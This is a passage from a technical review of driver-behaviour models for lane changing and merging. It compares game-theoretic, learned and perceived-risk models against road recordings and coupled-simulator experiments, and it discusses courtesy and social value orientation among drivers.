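This event is not a dilemma for the lane changer, because mutual cooperation (−0.030) is worth slightly less than mutual defection (0). Adding 0.5 to both payoffs in the first column changes them to 0.470 and 0.067, which turns the event into a stag hunt without changing the lane changer's predicted choices. Both versions fit the recordings equally well, so the choice between them depends only on the estimation penalty and the point at which the search stopped. Large enough additions would turn every event in which cooperating is not always the best choice into a dilemma, while large enough subtractions would leave no dilemmas at all.

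The rarity of chicken is therefore weak evidence against the merging game in the first section, which has the same pattern of best responses. The recordings also begin too late to test that game, because the lane changers had all already gone ahead with the change.

In a simulation in the same paper, Chung and colleagues placed 400 vehicles on a grid and let them copy the behaviour of neighbours with higher payoffs. Cooperation increased whether automated vehicles made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the traffic. But this result also depends on payoff differences that the recordings do not determine, because the copying rule compares vehicles whose opponents acted differently. The researchers also had to assume that automated vehicles treat each other as they treat human drivers.

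#### The limits of the recordings

Chung and colleagues say that their study is about method and that inaccuracies in the Waymo data rule out firm conclusions about drivers. They also regret that the data include no failed attempts. When a lag driver closes the gap and the lane changer gives up, no lane change takes place, so the encounter is not in the data. The sample therefore leaves out the lag drivers who defected most successfully.

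Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, checked the Waymo data against their own helicopter recordings of driverless taxis in Phoenix in 2023. They conclude that the Waymo data contain too few short headways and too little abrupt braking. One likely reason is that Waymo's software smooths each vehicle's track using later frames as well as earlier ones. A game-theoretic model most needs data on short gaps and sudden braking, because the lag driver's response matters most there.

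The comparison uses only 13 lane changes from Phoenix, all made by driverless taxis, and 200 from the Waymo data. Pairing each of the 13 with each of the 200 gives 2,600 comparisons, but these are not independent, so a significance test that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty. Zhang and colleagues also note that the Waymo clips date from before 2021, so newer software and different streets could explain part of the difference.

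### Comparing ways of solving the game

Chung and colleagues tested only QRE, but Sarkar and Czarnecki compared 25 models of how drivers reason. Their drone recordings of a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, contain 3,913 road users, including 264 pedestrians, and 43,765 decisions. The study covers turning vehicles and the traffic they meet, not lane changes, but it is one of the few to compare solution methods on a single set of recordings.

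In these models, a driver first chooses a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting, and then a path and speed for the next five seconds. Ten models are non-strategic, meaning all their drivers are level-0 optimists or pessimists. Ten more mix these drivers with level-1 drivers, and the remaining five use pure Nash equilibria with errors. The models also differ in how many paths drivers imagine for other vehicles. Some use one typical path for each manoeuvre, while others add the most extreme paths possible or random variations.

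The Nash models with errors fitted best overall, especially when drivers were assumed to imagine the extreme paths as well. Sarkar and Czarnecki then fitted each model to 75% of the data and tested it on the other 25%, repeating this 30 times. Most of the Nash models again did better than the rest, but the one in which drivers imagine a single path for each manoeuvre predicted worst of all 25. Sarkar and Czarnecki conclude that a self-driving car with too little computing power to consider several paths would do better with one of the simpler models.

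Whether the signal was red or green affected the results more than the choice of model did. Sarkar and Czarnecki use a precision parameter, much like λ, that is higher when drivers follow a model's predictions more closely. For all 25 models, its average was between 24 and 42 when the signal was green and between 144 and 369 when it was red. Drivers waiting at a red light are easy to predict, so these cases can make any model look accurate. The models did much worse when the signal was green, which is when turning drivers mostly have to judge gaps in oncoming traffic. For drivers with aggressive paths, a non-strategic, optimistic model did slightly better than the Nash models.

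Two features of the test limit what it can show about Nash equilibria. Sarkar and Czarnecki fixed the utility weights at 0.5 for respecting pedestrians and 0.25 each for keeping clear of vehicles and making progress, instead of estimating them. Other weights might change the ranking. The data also contain about 11 decisions per road user, taken a second apart. If the random split was by decision and not by driver, the models were tested partly on drivers whose other decisions were in the training data.

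### Tracing the 91.5% figure

Wang, Li and colleagues fitted a QRE model to discretionary lane changes in NGSIM and report that more than 91.5% of its predictions were correct, the highest accuracy often quoted for a lane-changing QRE (*Modeling bounded rationality in discretionary lane change with the quantal response equilibrium*, 2022). In their model, drivers become more rational as the decision goes on and they learn more about the traffic around them.

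Wang and colleagues say their model predicts better than the 2015 game by Talebpour and colleagues, a comparison Lian and colleagues also mention when they quote the figure. Beating another game may show that the model has better payoffs or a better solution method, but not that a game is necessary. The baseline matters especially for discretionary lane changes, because drivers usually stay in their lane. If they stayed in 90% of the recorded situations, always predicting "stay" would come within two percentage points of the published result.

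Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, tested the model on a harder problem, predicting whether a driver who could cut in front of another would change lanes within three seconds. The data come from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Song selected situations with a gap of 1.0 to 4.5 seconds between the lag car and the car ahead of it and a moderate difference in speed. Drivers changed lanes within that time in 21.5% of the samples.

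Song compared Wang and colleagues' model with four others whose utilities are estimated by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. The utilities in Wang and colleagues' model consist of predicted accelerations and the braking required to avoid a crash, while those in the other four combine a longer list of features using learned weights.

| | Accuracy | Recall, lane changes | Recall, stays | Balanced accuracy |
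|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always predict "stay"** | 78.5% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| **QRE of Wang and colleagues** | 59.8% | 39.0% | 74.3% | 57% |
| **Learned, basic features** | 75.1% | 33.4% | 90.1% | 62% |
| **Learned, more features** | 76.4% | 24.0% | 94.3% | 59% |
| **Learned, with recent history** | 72.1% | 49.0% | 83.1% | 66% |
| **Learned, with simulated futures** | 66.4% | 26.0% | 88.2% | 57% |

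All of the models are less accurate than a baseline that always predicts "stay". Song explains that the training gave extra weight to lane changes because a model that never predicts one would be useless as a warning system. That is a good reason to prefer balanced accuracy here, and all of the models beat the baseline on that measure. The best model takes into account how the situation developed over the previous half second.

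Song used different roads and kept only tight situations, which are harder to predict than ordinary driving, so the fall from 91.5% to 59.8% does not show that the original result was wrong.

Some of the published scores also contradict each other. Song gives the QRE a precision of 4.4% and emphasises that the best learned model, at 51.0%, is more than 11 times as precise. But predicting lane changes at random would have a precision of 21.5%, the share of samples in which they occurred. Together with the recalls in the table, that share implies a precision of about 29% and an accuracy of 67% for the QRE. The model with simulated futures has a published precision of 5.3% but an implied one of about 38%. The learned models probably predict better, but by much less than a factor of 11.

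#### Where the game drops out

Song presents the learned models as games solved by QRE. In three of them, however, cutting in has the same utility whether the lag driver yields or not. The lane changer's expected utility is then

*P*(yield) × *U* + (1 − *P*(yield)) × *U* = *U*

The probability of yielding cancels out, so the lag driver's response has no effect on the prediction. This simplification, which Song acknowledges, makes the three models one-sided. They include the most accurate model and the one with the highest balanced accuracy, so the study is better evidence for learning the utilities from data than for using a game. To test the game, Song would have to let the utility of cutting in depend on the lag driver's response and leave everything else unchanged.

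Song interprets the learned weights as drivers' priorities, for example that drivers are reluctant to leave a lane with a smooth ride. This interpretation needs care because the weights on safety when cutting in, and on comfort and efficiency when staying, are all exactly 2.000, the upper limit Song gives for the search. The best-fitting values may be larger, so the equal weights do not mean that drivers care equally about the three.

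### Comparisons with other predictors

The one-sided model built by Abassi and colleagues is a demanding benchmark. They used an automated search to find useful combinations of speeds and gaps in NGSIM, then put 16 of them into a logit that predicts whether a driver will change left, change right or stay. On 502 drivers not used to fit it, the logit reached a balanced accuracy of 67.4%. MOBIL reached 37.6%, barely better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. Adding more features did not help, which they take as a sign that a single snapshot of the traffic contains limited information. Consistent with this, Song's best result came from adding recent history.

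Balanced accuracy does not show how many false alarms a model produces. Suppose drivers start a lane change in 20 out of 1,000 moments, and a model correctly predicts 67% of the lane changes and 67% of the moments when drivers stay in lane. It predicts 13 of the 20 lane changes, but also 323 that do not happen. A traffic simulator built on those predictions would have cars changing lanes far too often unless the modeller adjusted the overall rate.

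In *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) tested a model based on theories of perception, decision-making and movement. It matched or outperformed established data-driven models of gap acceptance on several sets of recordings. A theory of how drivers think can therefore be useful for prediction, but this result does not show that game theory is the right one.

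The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) credits Kita with showing that game theory explains merging better than fixed gap thresholds do. A fixed threshold is a weak baseline, though, because it ignores speed. The review also lists as future work a test of whether game-theoretic models select equilibria realistically in conditions unlike those they were fitted to. Such a test would focus on encounters in which either driver could reasonably go first.

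## Experiments with two human drivers

Road recordings contain few encounters in which either driver could reasonably go first, and researchers cannot arrange more of them. In a simulator, researchers can choose both cars' starting positions and speeds, repeat the same encounter many times, and observe failed attempts as well as successful ones. They can also record how each driver uses the pedals. Recordings from a camera above a road must be smoothed to give usable accelerations, and the smoothing blurs any pedal input that lasts only a second. Instruments inside a car capture these inputs better, but only for that car's driver.

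Few simulator studies of merging have let two people respond to each other. *Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) describes two that did not. In one, participants watched videos of merges and chose how they would react. In the other, the second car followed predetermined controls. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink ran their experiment in a coupled simulator, where two people each control a car in the same simulated traffic. The paper's 2023 preprint, *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, gives the full regression results.

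### A merge without right of way

Nine pairs of volunteers took part. Each participant had a screen that showed two roads from above, merging at a single point. Each road had a 50-metre tunnel and then a 50-metre approach to the merge point. The computer drove both cars through the tunnels at constant speeds of about 10 metres per second (36 km/h), so that the participants could watch but not act. Once both cars were out, each participant controlled the speed of one car with a gas and a brake pedal, while the car steered itself. They had about five seconds before the merge point. A curtain separated the two participants, and headphones with music kept them from hearing each other.

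The drivers were instructed to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and neither car had right of way. The steering wheel vibrated when a driver strayed from the initial speed. A collision stopped the experiment for 20 seconds, which was longer than a trial.

Siebinga and colleagues used 11 combinations of starting positions and speeds, all of which would end in a collision if neither driver reacted. Each pair drove every combination ten times, for a total of 990 trials. Of these, 28 ended in a collision, including five of the 90 in which the cars started level and at the same speed.

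The two roads were equivalent, so neither participant was a lane changer or a lag driver. Their situation still had the same structure as the merging game with two equilibria, because one car had to go first and the other had to make room. Neither driver had right of way, so they had to settle who went first in some other way.

### Who went first

Starting positions and speeds largely decided which car went first. Ten of the 11 combinations gave the two cars different positions or speeds. In five of these, the same car went first in every trial that did not end in a collision, whichever pair was driving. In a sixth, the same car went first in all but one of those trials. In the other four, one car went first much more often than the other, but not always.

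Siebinga and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the results. Let *h* be the number of metres by which the left car would be ahead at the merge point if nobody reacted, and let *v* be how much faster it starts, in metres per second. For a typical pair, the fitted equation is

log-odds that the left driver goes first = −0.32 + 1.15*h* − 3.41*v*

Drivers are more likely to go first if they are due to arrive ahead, but less likely to if they are travelling faster than the other car. If both cars are due to arrive together and the left one is 0.8 m/s faster, its driver goes first in only about 5% of cases. If the right car is faster by the same amount, its driver goes first in 8% of cases. The difference comes from a small bias towards the right driver that is not statistically significant.

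The researchers attribute this to the cars' positions when the drivers take control. The faster car takes 4.8 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the merge point. The slower car covers only 46 metres in that time, so it must start 4 metres ahead for both to arrive together. The table gives the fitted probabilities for four of the combinations.

| Left car's projected position at the merge point | Left car's speed | Left car's position when control begins | Left driver goes first |
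|---|---|---|---|
| **Level** | Equal | Level | 42% |
| **Level** | 0.8 m/s faster | 4 m behind | 5% |
| **4 m ahead** | 0.8 m/s faster | Level | 82% |
| **4 m ahead** | Equal | 4 m ahead | 99% |

The third row shows that when the cars leave the tunnels side by side, the faster one usually goes first, so speed is not a disadvantage in itself. The coefficient on speed is −3.4 when the equation uses the projected position, but about +2.1 when it is rewritten to use the starting position. The participants seem to have let the car in front go first, and to have decided by speed mainly when neither was in front.

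This matters for games that need a rule for choosing between equilibria. One rule used at intersections makes the vehicle with the shorter time to the point of conflict the leader. In the table's second row the two times are equal, so the rule cannot pick a leader, yet the participants nearly always agreed on the same order. Siebinga and colleagues recommend that models use position and speed separately instead of combining them into one arrival time.

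They also conclude that differences between drivers matter only where neither car has a clear advantage, and warn against calling drivers rude or courteous based on who went first. The warning is sound, but the experiment may understate the differences between drivers. The instructions gave everyone the same aim and the vibrating wheel reinforced it, whereas on a road some drivers are late for work and others are in no hurry.

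### Agreement before the first move

In most trials without a collision, as soon as the drivers had control, the one who ended up going first accelerated and the other braked. Siebinga and colleagues infer that both had formed the same idea of who would go first while still in the tunnel.

The experiments also measured how long it took until the cars were no longer on a collision course. The preprint's fitted time is 1.6 seconds when the driver who goes first has no advantage, and 0.6 seconds when that driver has a projected lead of 4 metres at equal speeds. The drivers took longest when they started level at equal speeds, as one would expect in a game with two equally good equilibria.

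Game theorists often struggle to justify the assumption that each player correctly predicts the other's choice, and these results give it some support. But the participants were unusually well placed to predict each other. They watched both cars for about five seconds before either driver could act, and each faced the same opponent 110 times, usually someone they already knew. Siebinga and colleagues found no sign that the pairs were still learning after the practice trials. On a motorway, however, a lag driver may not notice a merging car until its driver has decided to go.

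### Holding the pedal between decisions

Plotted against time, the drivers' speeds form straight lines with sharp corners, often forming a triangle. A straight line means constant acceleration. The drivers held a pedal at one level for a while, then quickly changed to another. Siebinga and colleagues call this intermittent piecewise-constant control and cite earlier studies that found similar patterns in truck drivers on real roads and in steering in realistic simulators.

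Many driver models predict that speed follows a curve. For example, if a driver continually minimises the squared difference between the actual and the desired speed, the acceleration shrinks as the difference shrinks. The researchers take the straight lines and corners in the speed as evidence that people do not continuously optimise while they interact. They think that drivers look for a plan that is good enough and keep to it until it no longer is, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.

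The evidence counts against continuous optimisation but not against utilities in general. A driver who chose the best action at each decision, and then held the pedal because constant adjustment is tiring, would produce the same lines. A game like Kita's, with one decision to merge or give way, makes no prediction about pedals. Siebinga and colleagues also judged the pattern from plots instead of fitting an optimising model to the same inputs. Part of the pattern may come from the equipment, because the steering wheel began to vibrate only when the speed had changed by a certain amount, which could have prompted drivers to change their input then.

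### A model based on perceived risk

The three researchers set out an alternative to game theory in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023), and fitted a version of it to the experiment in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (2024). Each simulated driver in the 2024 version goes through these steps:

1. The driver plans a constant acceleration for the next six seconds. The plan keeps the speed close to the desired one and avoids strong acceleration, but takes no account of the other car unless risk requires it.
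2. The driver observes the other car's position, speed and acceleration, with some error in the speed. From these the driver forms a belief, which is a range of likely positions for every quarter of a second. The range is wider if the other car has recently changed its acceleration.
3. The driver compares the plan with the belief and calculates the probability of a collision. This is the perceived risk.
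4. If the risk rises above a personal upper threshold, the driver makes a new plan that brings it well below a lower threshold. Otherwise the driver keeps the old plan.
5. Once the risk has stayed below the lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver makes another plan to return to the desired speed.

The constant accelerations come from the first step and the decision moments from the last two. The thresholds also determine which driver acts to avoid a collision. In the third pair, the left driver's upper threshold is 0.49 and the right driver's is 0.63, so the risk reaches the left driver's threshold first as the cars approach. That driver usually brakes, which lowers the risk for both, and the right driver doesn't have to act. The two people in this pair behaved in much the same way.

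Across all 18 drivers, the upper thresholds range from 0.49 to 0.74. These numbers are more safely read as settings of the model, since they depend on how wide its belief distributions are. Read literally, they would mean that the drivers did nothing until they thought the chance of a crash was about 50% or higher.

#### How the researchers fitted it

The size of a driver's reaction is little help in estimating the threshold, because the model only determines whether the risk has crossed it. Siebinga and colleagues therefore searched a grid of 25 upper and 25 lower thresholds. For each of the 625 pairs and each starting combination, they simulated one driver against a car at constant speed and recorded the driver's change of speed after one second. They then looked for the thresholds that best matched each participant's change of speed in the first second of each trial. They used a regression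 on the results to estimate two thresholds per driver and a small adjustment for position and speed that is the same for everyone. Being 4 metres ahead, for instance, raises a driver's upper threshold by about 0.01.

The researchers set ten further values by hand, and tuned some of these, including the amount of random error, to resemble the human data.

#### What it reproduced

In 990 simulated trials, the model produced 29 collisions, compared with 28 in the experiment. The average gap at the merge point was 4.8 metres in the simulations and 4.5 metres in the experiment. Plots of simulated speed had the same straight lines and corners as those of the human drivers, and the model largely reproduced which driver in each pair did more to avoid a collision. In the simulations, a driver due to arrive ahead was more likely to go first and a faster driver was less likely to, though speed had a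 weaker effect than it did in people.

The model did worse on individual gaps, overestimating some small ones and underestimating some large ones. It also occasionally brought a car to a complete stop, which no participant did. In two of these trials, the simulated left driver accelerated, then changed strategy and braked, but the right driver had already begun to brake in response to the acceleration. Human drivers also misread each other in this way, but the result was a collision or a smaller change of speed.

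Matching the pedal inputs, the gaps and the order of the cars with one mechanism is an achievement, since most merging models attempt only one of these. But the researchers tested the model on the same drivers and starting combinations they had used to fit it. Much of the outcome could also be predicted from the first second, because the drivers' first actions usually revealed who would go first. Predicting the behaviour of pairs whose data the researchers had not used would be a stronger test.

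Small changes in the thresholds can also change which car goes first. In a simulation with the 2023 version, Siebinga and colleagues slightly raised a cautious driver's lower threshold, which made the driver revise the plan more often. During one revision, the driver found no safe way to brake, so accelerated instead and went first. Small errors in estimating a threshold could also reverse a prediction.

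### Do games assume rational drivers who do not communicate?

Siebinga and colleagues built their framework because they object that players in game models rationally maximise utility, cannot communicate and, in most of the models, choose from a few named actions. These objections hold for Kita's game and many later ones, but not for game theory in general, which is less restrictive.

The usual reply to the objection about rationality is quantal response equilibrium, which allows for drivers' mistakes. Ji and Levinson, who build game models themselves, say real drivers may make them. But quantal response equilibrium describes how often a driver picks the worse action, not when the driver decides, so it cannot by itself explain why people hold a pedal still.

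Threshold aggregation comes closer to satisficing, since a driver stops caring about extra safety once an action is safe enough. The risk-based model still optimises, since each new plan is the one with the lowest cost that satisfies the limit on risk. Its larger difference from a game is that its drivers only extrapolate the other car's motion, whereas a player in a game considers what the other driver wants and how they will respond. If the risk-based model can reproduce most of what happened in the experiment, people may need much less strategic reasoning to merge than an equilibrium implies.

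Non-cooperative games can include communication, through indicators as in *To Signal or Not to Signal?* or through movement as in Yu, Tseng and Langari's game. In a signalling game, one player knows something the other does not, and takes an action from which the other can draw conclusions.

The risk-based model also uses a fairly weak definition of communication. The drivers have no indicators or headlights to flash, so they communicate only through the positions, speeds and accelerations of their cars. The framework would allow a driver to slow down purely to show that the other can go first, but in both published versions each driver simply carries out a plan while the other watches. By this definition, any game that starts each round from the cars' current positions and speeds also includes communication. The risk-based model, like most games, leaves out the more interesting case, in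 which a driver moves in a certain way *in order to* be understood.

The third objection applies mainly to games that drivers play once. In Yu, Tseng and Langari's game, drivers choose a new acceleration every 0.3 seconds, and the accumulated payoffs in Kang and Rakha's repeated game resemble sticking to a plan. But the modelled drivers in both games revise their decisions at fixed intervals, while the participants seem to have revised theirs when something changed.

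Frequent revision alone does not make a game safer. In Solernou and colleagues' simulation of a short on-ramp, Yu, Tseng and Langari's game produced about as many lane-change crashes as the one-shot game at every level of traffic.

Siebinga and colleagues compare their risk-based model with human drivers, but not with a game fitted to the same trials. That comparison would be stronger evidence than these arguments. They have published the recordings as *Data underlying the publication* (2022), so another researcher could fit a quantal response model or a repeated game to some of the pairs of drivers and test it against the risk-based model on the rest.

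### From the screen to the road

The view from above made merging much easier than it is on a motorway, where a lane changer has to judge the speed of a car in a mirror, often in a second or less. Participants saw both cars all the time, and Siebinga and colleagues accept that this probably made the results less variable. Participants also could not steer. A real lane changer can edge towards the line to show that they mean to go and put pressure on the lag driver, but a driver in the experiment could do this only by accelerating.

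Because drivers were told to keep their initial speed, going first had no value in itself. The penalty for a crash was also very small. A driver who lets the other car get one length further ahead loses about half a second at these speeds. With a 20-second penalty, a driver who cared only about time would accept a crash in one trial out of 40 to avoid that loss. One trial in 35 ended in a crash. The similarity may be a coincidence, but people do not accept such odds on a motorway. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that the mild penalty may have encouraged risky driving. They argue that it should not affect the differences between starting combinations or the way people used the pedals. This is more convincing for the pedals than for the starting combinations, since right of way, for instance, could easily outweigh a lead of a few metres.

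In *The relation between humans' interactive behavior and fixation behavior*, a master's thesis from the same university, Bogaart (2023) tested a more realistic version. Seven pairs of drivers wore virtual-reality headsets, saw the road from the driver's seat and steered for themselves. The two drivers in a pair started at 50 km/h each, at 55 and 45, or at 60 and 40. As before, they would have collided if neither had reacted. The approach was 325 metres long.

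When speeds were unequal, the slower car was in front, and it went first in 78% of trials. This supports the main result of the first experiment, but the pairs differed far more than in that experiment. In two pairs the car in front went first 94% of the time, and in another only 38%. Personal differences may therefore matter more when drivers have a normal view and more time. Part of the result comes from the design, because each driver took control when they left their own tunnel. At 55 and 45 km/h, the driver in front could act almost five seconds before the other.

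Bogaart's drivers also kept returning to a collision course after leaving it, moving on and off one about five or six times per trial. Bogaart therefore measured the time until they left it for good. The median was 6.3 seconds at equal speeds and 10.3 seconds at 55 and 45 km/h, whereas in the first experiment equal speeds and positions had taken longest. The two results may still be consistent, because Bogaart started timing when the first car left its tunnel, and the head start of almost five seconds is enough to account for the difference.

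The headsets recorded which way drivers turned their heads, which is only a rough guide to where they looked. Drivers in front faced the other car for 31% of the approach. Drivers behind did so for 24% at 55 and 45 km/h, and 18% at 60 and 40 km/h. Drivers behind probably looked at the other car more than these figures suggest, since they could see it without turning. Even so, people do not watch each other continuously, although the risk-based model assumes they do. Some of them may have changed their plans when they looked across, rather than when the risk reached a threshold.

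Bogaart lists several faults in the set-up. The cars had no mirrors, participants found speed hard to judge, and a software error slowed a car slightly whenever its driver took control. The long approach probably caused some of the repeated conflicts. These problems make the exact times unreliable but are unlikely to explain why one pair so often reversed the order that the others preferred.

### Simulators and connected vehicles

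In *A game theory-based approach for modelling mandatory lane-changing behaviour*, Ali, Zheng and colleagues (2019) built a game for ordinary traffic and extended it to a connected environment, in which drivers receive information about the vehicles around them. Such traffic is still rare and recordings of it are scarce, so they collected data in an advanced driving simulator. They estimated the models from the simulator data and NGSIM data with two nested calculations, as Liu and colleagues had done.

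Ali and colleagues scored their models on single lane changes, counting correct detections and false alarms and measuring errors in the predicted time and place. The models predicted mandatory lane changes accurately and did better than earlier game models, but this comparison doesn't show how a one-sided model would have done.

The study also provides less information about lag drivers than the coupled experiments do. According to *Interactive merging behavior in a coupled driving simulator*, the 2022 paper that introduced the coupled method, earlier merging experiments focused on one driver's behaviour. Single-driver experiments can show how a lane changer uses a message about the gap, but not how two people negotiate over the gap.

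A simulator can still isolate the effect of information, because the same person can drive with and without it. In *Comparing the usefulness of a connected environment during mandatory and discretionary lane-changings*, 78 participants made both kinds of lane change under three conditions, in random order: without any aids, with messages delivered perfectly, and with messages delivered late. The late messages are useful for testing a game model because they make a driver confident in outdated beliefs. In the motorway example, where the lag car closes at 5 metres per second, a one-second-old message overstates the gap by 5 metres.

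Researchers have also begun to pair human drivers with vehicle controllers in simulators. In *Mandatory lane-changing decision and control method based on game theory*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a game-based controller with three human drivers who had different driving tendencies. They describe the study as preliminary, and three people are too few to show how drivers in general would respond.

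## Courtesy and concern for the other driver

Lag drivers often slow down to let a car in, although they have right of way and lose time by it. They may care how the lane changer fares, follow a norm such as taking turns where two lanes become one, want to avoid a crash with someone who could merge anyway, or expect other drivers to return the favour. A model built on the wrong explanation can still match recorded merges, but its predictions will be wrong when conditions change. Suppose a road authority puts up posts that keep lane changers from forcing their way in until the last 50 metres. Lag drivers who yield to avoid a crash would stop yielding before that point, while considerate drivers would still let cars in there.

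### Two formulas for concern

The politeness factor *p* in MOBIL makes a lane change less attractive if it slows the drivers behind:

*a′*(lane changer) − *a*(lane changer) > *p* × (acceleration lost by the drivers behind) + threshold

The drivers behind are the lag driver and whoever was following the lane changer in the old lane. Typical values of *p* range from 0, for a purely selfish driver, to 0.5. Suppose the lane changer would gain 0.6 m/s², the lag driver would lose 1 m/s², nobody else is affected and the threshold is 0.2 m/s². The lane changer moves over only if *p* is below 0.4.

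This courtesy is the lane changer's, and it mostly consists of not cutting in. Treiber and Kesting point out in *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* that courtesy can also make a slow driver move aside for a faster one behind. But a merging car is ahead of the lag driver, so the formula gives the lag driver no reason to move over for it.

Social value orientation comes from psychology, where it describes how people like to divide rewards between themselves and someone else. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, write it as an angle φ:

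*U* = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other's payoff

An egoistic driver has an angle of 0°, a prosocial driver 45° and an altruistic driver 90°. A competitive driver, at −45°, likes to do better than the other driver. Dividing the formula by cos φ gives the driver's own payoff plus tan φ times the other's, so below 90° the angle is another way of writing a politeness weight. The two forms differ slightly in models where drivers make errors, because the angle also reduces the weight on the driver's own payoff, to 0.71 at 45°. Both forms add the two drivers' payoffs, so the payoffs need a common unit.

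### A considerate lag driver in the merging game

Let the lag driver in the first section's table add *w* times the lane changer's payoff to their own. The lag driver's utilities become:

| | Lag driver yields | Lag driver holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lane changer merges** | 1 + 3*w* | −4 − 5*w* |
| **Lane changer waits** | 0 | 2 |

If the lane changer would wait, yielding is never the lag driver's better reply, however much weight the lag driver gives to the lane changer's payoff. The lane changer gets 0 in both cells of the waiting row, so yielding only lowers the lag driver's own payoff by 2. Even a fully altruistic lag driver, at 90°, would be indifferent between yielding and not yielding.

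A selfish lag driver already yields to a lane changer who merges, and only a malicious one, with *w* below −5/8, would hold. Concern therefore leaves both equilibria in place, but it can change which one the lag driver prefers. Merge/yield gives the lag driver more utility than wait/hold if 1 + 3*w* is greater than 2, which means *w* above one third or φ above about 18°. A lag driver with this much concern who moves first will open the gap. Concern also makes a lag driver who is unsure whether the other car will merge readier to yield. Yielding has the higher expected utility if the chance of a merge is above 2/(7 + 8*w*), which is 29% for a selfish driver and 13% for one with a weight of 1.

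#### Why one yield proves little

A lag driver with *w* = 0.5 gains 9 by yielding instead of holding when the other driver merges, and loses 2 by yielding when the other driver waits. A selfish lag driver who values a conflict at −8 instead of −4 has the same gain and loss, so researchers cannot use recordings of simultaneous choices to tell the two drivers apart.

If the lag driver moves first, only a considerate one opens a gap. Opening a gap for someone who is plainly waiting is therefore better evidence of concern than braking for a car that is already crossing the line, although a driver who takes turns might also open one.

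*Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) gives each driver two hidden parameters, one for personal goals and one for concern for other drivers. In an example from *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023), two motorway drivers have the same personal goal, to avoid the effort of braking or steering. The egoistic driver ignores a merging car, while the prosocial driver may slow down or move over. An egoistic driver who wanted a long gap ahead might also slow down, so one manoeuvre is not enough to infer both parameters.

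To separate the explanations, researchers need many encounters in which one condition changes and the others stay the same:

| Explanation | Lag drivers should yield more often if |
|---|---|
| **Concern** | the lane changer has more to lose by waiting, at the same danger and delay to the lag driver |
| **Taking turns** | they have not yet let a car in |
| **Avoiding risk** | a forced merge is more likely, or a crash would be worse |
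| **Return of the favour** | they expect to meet the other driver again, or others who matter to them are watching |

Researchers could test turn-taking by using recordings to follow lag drivers who have let one car in and see whether they let in the next. On a ramp, it is harder to tell whether a lag driver yields out of concern or fear, because a lane changer who is running out of road has more to lose and is also more likely to force a merge. Researchers could try to separate these motives in a coupled simulator by varying the lane changer's reward for arriving early and telling only the lag driver about it.

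Some recent models explain giving way without assuming any concern for the other driver. Wang, Wang and He (2026), in *Risk appetite-enhanced game-theoretic approach for modelling mandatory lane-changing behaviour*, base a merging game on drivers' appetite for risk. In *Vehicle game lane-changing mechanism and strategy evolution based on trajectory data*, main-lane drivers give way early in the merging section because they would lose more time later.

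### Estimating concern from recorded driving

The merging game is a counterexample to Schwarting and colleagues' argument that purely selfish drivers would never brake for a car turning across their path. The researchers' estimates are more interesting. They took 92 merges into congested traffic from NGSIM's recordings of US Highway 101 and learned the drivers' payoffs from the same source. To estimate a driver's angle, they used a game to predict the driver's path for each possible angle and chose the angle whose prediction came closest to the real path.

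| Method | Squared position error, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| **Each driver treats the others as moving obstacles** | 1.00 |
| **Game with selfish drivers** | 0.95 |
| **Game with the best fixed angle** | 0.82 |
| **Game with an angle updated during the merge** | 0.75 |

The paper's reported 25% improvement comes from the last row. These are squared errors, so the typical error in metres fell by about 13%. Schwarting and colleagues seem to have picked the best fixed angle with hindsight, which would make the fixed angle's result look better than a real forecast. Updating the angle also gives the model an extra number to adjust during the merge. A fair comparison would be with a model of a selfish driver that updates the driver's preferred gap in the same way.

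In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues show in detail, the lag driver's estimated social value orientation is egoistic at two seconds. It is more prosocial at five seconds, when the lag driver drops back, and egoistic again once the other car has merged. Psychologists use social value orientation to describe differences between people, and a person's character is unlikely to change twice in a few seconds. The estimate may describe little more than who is making room at the moment.

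They also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*P* < 0.002). But merging drivers are running out of road, and any urgency that the learned payoffs don't capture would look like competitiveness.

#### Later tests

Later studies have mostly looked at intersections. In *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation*, Tong, Wen and colleagues (2023) report that the angle describes interactions better than measurements such as speed. Their method also reproduced recorded paths more accurately than behaviour cloning, which imitates drivers' actions directly. This supports using the angle to summarise behaviour, but it does not test whether the behaviour comes from concern for others rather than from fear or custom.

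*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) estimated a similar score for left turns across oncoming traffic, with positive values for cooperative drivers. When the turning driver yielded, turning drivers averaged 0.19 and oncoming drivers, who had right of way, averaged 0.02, which is close to selfish. But these encounters began with the turning car an average of 7.4 seconds from the crossing point and the oncoming car only 1.8 seconds away. Most of the turning drivers would have arrived second anyway, so they gave up very little by yielding.

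Drivers without right of way scored as more cooperative in those left turns but more competitive in Schwarting and colleagues' merges. The drivers' roles and the urgency of the manoeuvre could explain this reversal, but a stable personal trait would not.

#### Differences between drivers and countries

In the laboratory studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are individualistic. Those studies ask people to divide rewards, so the same shares may not hold when people drive.

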